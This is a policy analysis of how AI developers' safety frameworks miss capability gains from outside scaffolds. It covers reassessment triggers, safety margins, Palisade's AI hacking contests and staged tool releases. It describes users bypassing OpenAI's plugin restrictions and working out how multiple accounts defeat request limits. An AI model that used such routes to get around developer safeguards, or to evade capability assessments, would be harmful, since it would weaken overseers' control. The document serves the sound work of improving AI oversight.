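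An outsider's scaffold doesn't create a new version, so it doesn't start this process. Google does review outside evaluations and incidents after release, and may revise its assessment in response. A striking community result could therefore lead to a reassessment, at Google's discretion. Google may also skip the full assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers, so in some cases such a release could provide evidence for the full assessment.

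Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on scheduled reports. Under the version in force since July, the company publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months. It also separately analyses any model it releases that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A new scaffold doesn't trigger a report or a separate analysis, although the next Risk Report has to cover the model anyway. A report's cut-off date can be up to 30 days before publication, so if a scaffold appears just after that date, the first report to cover it might come out about seven months later.

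The policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research. None specifically covers hacking, where outside scaffolds have produced some of the clearest gains.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy came closer to a rule about scaffolds. From October 2024, it required the company to reassess its models after a fourfold rise in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or after six months of accumulated "post-training enhancements", a term Davidson and colleagues use for scaffolds as well as further training. The interval had been three months, but Anthropic found that this led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the rule now appears only in the list of past changes.

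One clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) could apply to a scaffold. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) points out that the clause covers any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, even one used only inside the company. OpenAI decides what counts as substantial, and the clause seems to be meant for its own agents, not its customers'. The framework also treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on the capability people may later get from a model.

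OpenAI is now changing these rules. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way after GPT‑6 Astra had come close to the critical threshold for cybersecurity. When OpenAI decided in September that Astra had reached that threshold, its *Path to Astra* described the model's effective capability, meaning what it could do "with the right tools and access". But *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published four weeks later, again ties safety work to training by calling for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

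The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most explicit about tools. A company that signs the code must update its report on a model when it has reason to think its justification for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. The code's examples include the model gaining access to additional tools and material changes in how other systems incorporate it. A powerful community scaffold would fit those examples if the company learned of it and considered the change material. Signatories must also generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI publicly summarizes its practices under the code in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which operates alongside its Preparedness Framework.

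### Why a frozen model can still improve

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that companies already test with good scaffolds, but at the wrong times. If someone rewrites the scaffold between two assessments, there is no training event to prompt the developer to reassess the model. Their paper is about coding agents that rewrite their own scaffolds, but the point also applies when outsiders rewrite them.

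The argument begins with an agent that revises a program repeatedly. Suppose each draft has a quality score between 0 and 1, and the first draft scores 0.6. All later gains together cannot exceed 0.4, so the gain per round must eventually shrink toward zero. In general, if η₁, η₂ and so on are the gains from successive rounds and B is the highest score the agent can reach, then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − (score of the first draft).

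Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude from this that the gains can avoid levelling off only if the set of edits the agent can reach keeps growing. In their example, an agent is stuck because a test passes or fails unpredictably. It writes a small script to isolate the fault and keeps the script for later rounds. The agent can then check repairs that it couldn't check before, although the model's weights are the same.

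The conclusion for oversight assumes that rewriting a scaffold can enlarge the set of reachable edits without changing the weights, and that each set of weights has a ceiling that no scaffold the model can build will let it pass. If both assumptions are true, progress with fixed weights must stop at some point, but it may come in jumps until then. A regulator or developer that checks only for retraining would miss those jumps.

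The second assumption is less reassuring for community scaffolds than for ones the model writes itself. It limits what a model can do with scaffolds it could build, but a person can attach a database or a specialist program that the model could never have produced. A developer worried about outsiders therefore can't be sure of even the upper limit on what the model can do.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues did not run the experiment that would test their main claim. That experiment would use the same model with four scaffolds: one with no tools, one that could run tests, one that could also search code, and one that could write new tools during a run and keep them. The researchers would record the gain per round and pass@k. If pass@k were the same for all four, the claim would be wrong for those scaffolds, and a check on the model alone would miss nothing.

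One experiment measured how much a coding agent improved over four rounds on 55 real software issues. With Claude Sonnet, the average gain fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029. But the agent stopped working on a task once it had passed, which by itself makes later gains smaller, and the scaffold never grew. The amount of changed code also fell over time in 401 real programming sessions with AI, and in 9,395 sessions by programmers before AI tools existed. Such data cannot show whether a fixed set of reachable edits caused the slowdown.

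Kim and colleagues found that new scaffolds let a model with unchanged weights solve more of AppWorld's hard tasks within 128 attempts, which supports the first assumption. The scaffolds added very little to pass@64 on LawBench, so the effect depends on the task.

### A trigger that a developer could use

No company could run a full assessment for every change to every scaffold, since OpenCode alone averaged 18 releases a week. A developer could instead run a smaller set of dangerous-capability tests each month with the strongest public scaffolds, and add a round whenever an outsider's published result beats its own by a set amount.

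If important scaffolds appear at random times, monthly testing would detect one an average of about two weeks after it appears, while testing every six months would take an average of three months to detect it. Each test would need several runs because results vary even with the same scaffold, and a single run could easily trigger a false alarm or miss a real gain.

This would have caught SWE-agent, which anyone could download, but it would miss a scaffold that a company keeps secret or a criminal builds. It also alerts the developer to a danger only after the public has access, so the developer needs a response ready. The developer might tighten the safety filters for one type of request, or move one feature back to vetted customers. Either would disrupt far fewer people than Anthropic did when it had to switch off Fable 5.

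### Leaving a margin

A developer can leave a margin for scaffolds that nobody has written yet by applying strict safeguards while a model is still somewhat short of the dangerous level. Google sets "alert thresholds" for this purpose, which are meant to be reached early enough that a model does not become dangerous before its next full assessment.

Deciding how early a warning should come requires a forecast of how much the model will improve before its next assessment. Suppose that new scaffolds and similar techniques improve a released model each year as much as multiplying its training compute by g would. If the next assessment is t years away, the developer should leave a margin of gᵗ in training compute. With the informal estimate of a threefold gain per year, the margin is about 1.7 for six months, 3 for a year, and about 47 for the three and a half years that GPT‑4 spent in the API.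 If the true rate were tenfold a year, the margins would be about 3, 10 and more than 3,000.

The threefold figure is a poor basis for such a decision because it was not an estimate for released models. Gains from scaffolds also come in jumps. Most techniques in Davidson and colleagues' survey were each equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute, and a single one of that size could use up a margin meant to last a year.

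It is also unclear how separate gains combine. Two techniques that each match a fivefold increase in compute would together match a 25-fold increase if they fixed unrelated weaknesses, but little more than a fivefold increase if they fixed the same one. The developer then has to estimate how much that added compute would improve an ability such as breaking into a company network, and the relationship differs from test to test.

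Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give warning while a model was still well short of a threshold. The company later abandoned this numerical margin. According to Anthropic's (2026) log of changes to the policy, a review had found by October 2024 that the tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer, and that the company's methods could not predict one with confidence. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic considered the resulting risk small.

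A developer's test that understates what a model can do reduces any margin the developer leaves. If the developer leaves a factor of six but its own test understates the model's capability by a factor of three, only a factor of two remains to cover everything outsiders may invent.

The company replaced the sixfold buffer with more general requirements. Its testers had to match the effort they expected from attackers and estimate informally how later advances would affect the results. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues object that no fixed margin can solve the problem, since it would have to cover scaffold changes that do not trigger a new assessment. This is a fair criticism of a margin that a developer sets once and never revises. It applies less to Google's margin, because Google can test more often or move its alert thresholds if someone notices that progress is faster than expected.

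A developer can avoid some of the forecasting by taking a precaution as soon as it can no longer confidently rule out a danger. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that such judgements were becoming difficult and subjective. For that reason, it had already promised a report on sabotage risks for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold. But writing a report is a much smaller burden than delaying a release, and a company may be slower to take burdensome precautions on the same uncertain evidence.

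### Palisade's two competitions

A developer could pay outsiders to show what they can achieve, rather than guess. The best-documented trial of this idea is a pair of capture-the-flag contests that Petrov and Volkov organised for Palisade Research in March 2025. They ran both with Hack The Box, which hosts such events, and let AI agents compete against human teams.

The first contest lasted 48 hours. Of the 403 teams that registered, 158 solved at least one of the 20 challenges. Palisade offered $7,500 in prizes. It chose cryptography and reverse-engineering challenges that an agent could solve on its own computer, and used its existing React&Plan agent to set the difficulty so that AI would solve about half of them. The second contest began five days after the first ended and had 8,129 human teams and a wider range of challenges.

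| Agent | Who entered it | First contest (20 challenges) | Second contest (62 challenges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Security start-up | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade Claude Code | The organisers | 19 | 5 |
| FCT | Leading AI developer | 19 | Did not enter |
| Imperturbable | Individual | 19 | Did not enter |
| Cyagent | Researchers | 18 | Did not enter |
| Project S1ngularity | Individual | 14 | Did not enter |
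| Palisade React&Plan | The organisers | 14 | 2 |
| Palisade Aider | The organisers | Did not enter | 3 |

Four of the seven agents in the first contest solved 19 challenges, far more than Palisade had expected, and the best of them finished 20th overall. Crowdsourcing explains only part of this result, though Petrov and Volkov see it as evidence of crowdsourcing's power. One of the four was Claude Code, a product already on the market, which Palisade itself had simply prompted to solve such challenges. Another came from a leading AI developer. React&Plan, the agent Palisade used to set the difficulty, also did better than expected, solving 14 challenges instead of 10.

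The contest gave better evidence of how much effort a scaffold takes. Imperturbable's builder spent 17 hours on the agent, adapting Claude Code and an existing security scaffold called EnIGMA. Most of the work went into prompts that stopped the model from guessing flags, made it inspect each task before choosing a strategy and recommended tools it could use more easily. CAI's team had spent about 500 hours on its scaffold. Both agents solved 19 challenges, though CAI reached that total sooner.

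It is worrying for a developer that one person can match a team's work in about two days. But the contest was too easy to show how much the other 483 hours spent on CAI had improved it, since neither agent could have scored higher than 20.

The second contest separated the agents much more clearly. CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges and finished 859th, while Palisade's Claude Code agent, which had equalled it a week earlier, solved only 5. About two thirds of the challenges required interacting with another machine over a network, and Palisade had not designed its scaffold for this. A developer that had relied on the first contest would have thought the two scaffolds equally good. Imperturbable did not enter the second contest, so nobody knows whether 17 hours of work would have been enough there.

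Palisade had difficulty recruiting participants. It invited nine start-ups that build AI for attacking systems, but none accepted and most did not reply. Petrov and Volkov suggest that these companies either have their own customers and do not need publicity, or prove themselves in other ways, such as rankings on bug-bounty sites. One of three invited research groups took part, as did one of two leading AI developers. CAI's team and the individual entrants joined without an invitation.

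### A bounty inside a limited stage

A developer could run such a contest while only a few people have access to a new model. The developer would admit a group of builders, give them dangerous tasks on isolated computers, and pay for scaffolds that do better than its own. This would help most with effort and visibility, two of the four conditions for a reassuring limited stage. Contestants would be trying to find the model's limits, whereas partners in an ordinary preview mostly try to get their own work done. Contestants would also have to hand over their scaffolds to collect the prize, and the developer could close their accounts immediately if necessary.

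Palisade's experience suggests that cash alone may not attract enough people. Two of its 14 invitations succeeded, and at that rate a developer would have to send about 350 to get 50 teams. Early access to a new model, like XBOW's access to GPT‑5.5, would probably attract a security company more than a share of $7,500.

The prize rules would affect how much the developer learned. Paying for the highest total rewards everyone for solving the same easy tasks. In Palisade's first contest, the four best agents each solved all but one challenge. Paying for tasks that the developer's own scaffold had never solved would test more directly for an elicitation gap and give contestants a reason to try something unusual instead of copying the leader.

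A two-day contest or a two-week preview is still so short that it favours people who already have a scaffold. A developer could instead hold the contest earlier, on a model that is already public, and then run the winning scaffolds on the unreleased model before giving any outsider access to it.

The UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tried something similar in late 2024. It offered to buy or license scaffolds that improved agents' planning, execution and coding. Builders had to adapt them to Inspect, the institute's testing software, which would make them easier to reuse with later models. They had until 14 December to propose an idea and until 15 March 2025 at the latest to deliver it, far longer than the thirteen-day GPT‑5.6 preview.

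The institute expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development for new test tasks. At that rate, CAI's 500 hours would have cost £50,000 to £100,000. Palisade got its results for $7,500 in prizes because entrants brought scaffolds they had built largely at their own expense. A developer that wanted original work on, say, industrial control systems would probably have to pay for most of it.

Such a contest would still leave out people who intend to use their scaffolds for crime and who may think of approaches that paid contestants don't. It would also pay people to develop dangerous methods. The developer could require secrecy and keep the code, but the contestants would remember how it worked. For the most dangerous tasks, a small group under contract might be safer than an open contest, though it would try fewer ideas.

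### Withholding the tools

A developer could also stage a release by tool instead of by user. It would first release a frontier model without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding, then add these after the early period had revealed any problems. Trusted users could get them sooner. OpenAI did something similar when it tested plugins in 2023, but AutoGPT's users bypassed the restrictions within about a week.

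They could do this because the scaffold carries out the commands and needs only text from the model. To prevent this, the developer would have to forbid customers' programs from acting on the model's answers. Such a rule would be very hard to define, because even a program that saves a translation to a file acts on an answer.

The developer can make loops slower and more expensive by offering the new model only in its own chat product at first, or by opening the API with a strict limit on requests. Suppose a certain attack takes 50 requests and succeeds 5% of the time. A customer who can send 10,000 requests a day gets 200 attempts and will almost certainly succeed. With a limit of 100 requests a day, the customer gets two attempts and about a 10% chance of success. But someone with ten accounts gets 20 attempts and a 64% chance, so the limit protects people only if the developer can also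 link accounts or verify identities.

Developers can keep some capabilities from outsiders. Outsiders cannot fine-tune a hosted model without permission, because fine-tuning runs on the developer's computers. They also cannot replicate features that depend on information the API never returns. GPT‑6 Astra, for example, did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when OpenAI's own features preserved its hidden reasoning. Community builders never receive that reasoning, so they cannot save it, and holding back those features would have limited what they could do, at least on that test.

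A developer might also keep its best scaffold private, particularly if it trained the model to use that scaffold. This would probably achieve less, because companies' own coding products have mostly performed about as well as simple scaffolds that anyone can download. An attacker would usually lose little by using one of those instead.

All these restrictions delay harm, but they also delay the evidence that the stage was supposed to give the developer. If outsiders can't run the model in a long loop, they won't discover what it does in one, and the developer can infer almost nothing about the next stage from a quiet first one.

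The developer can reduce this conflict by giving the full tools to a small group of paid or vetted builders while the public has only the limited version. The builders would look for dangerous scaffolds before most people could run them cheaply. How long they have depends partly on competitors, since a public API for a similar model lets everyone else start building.
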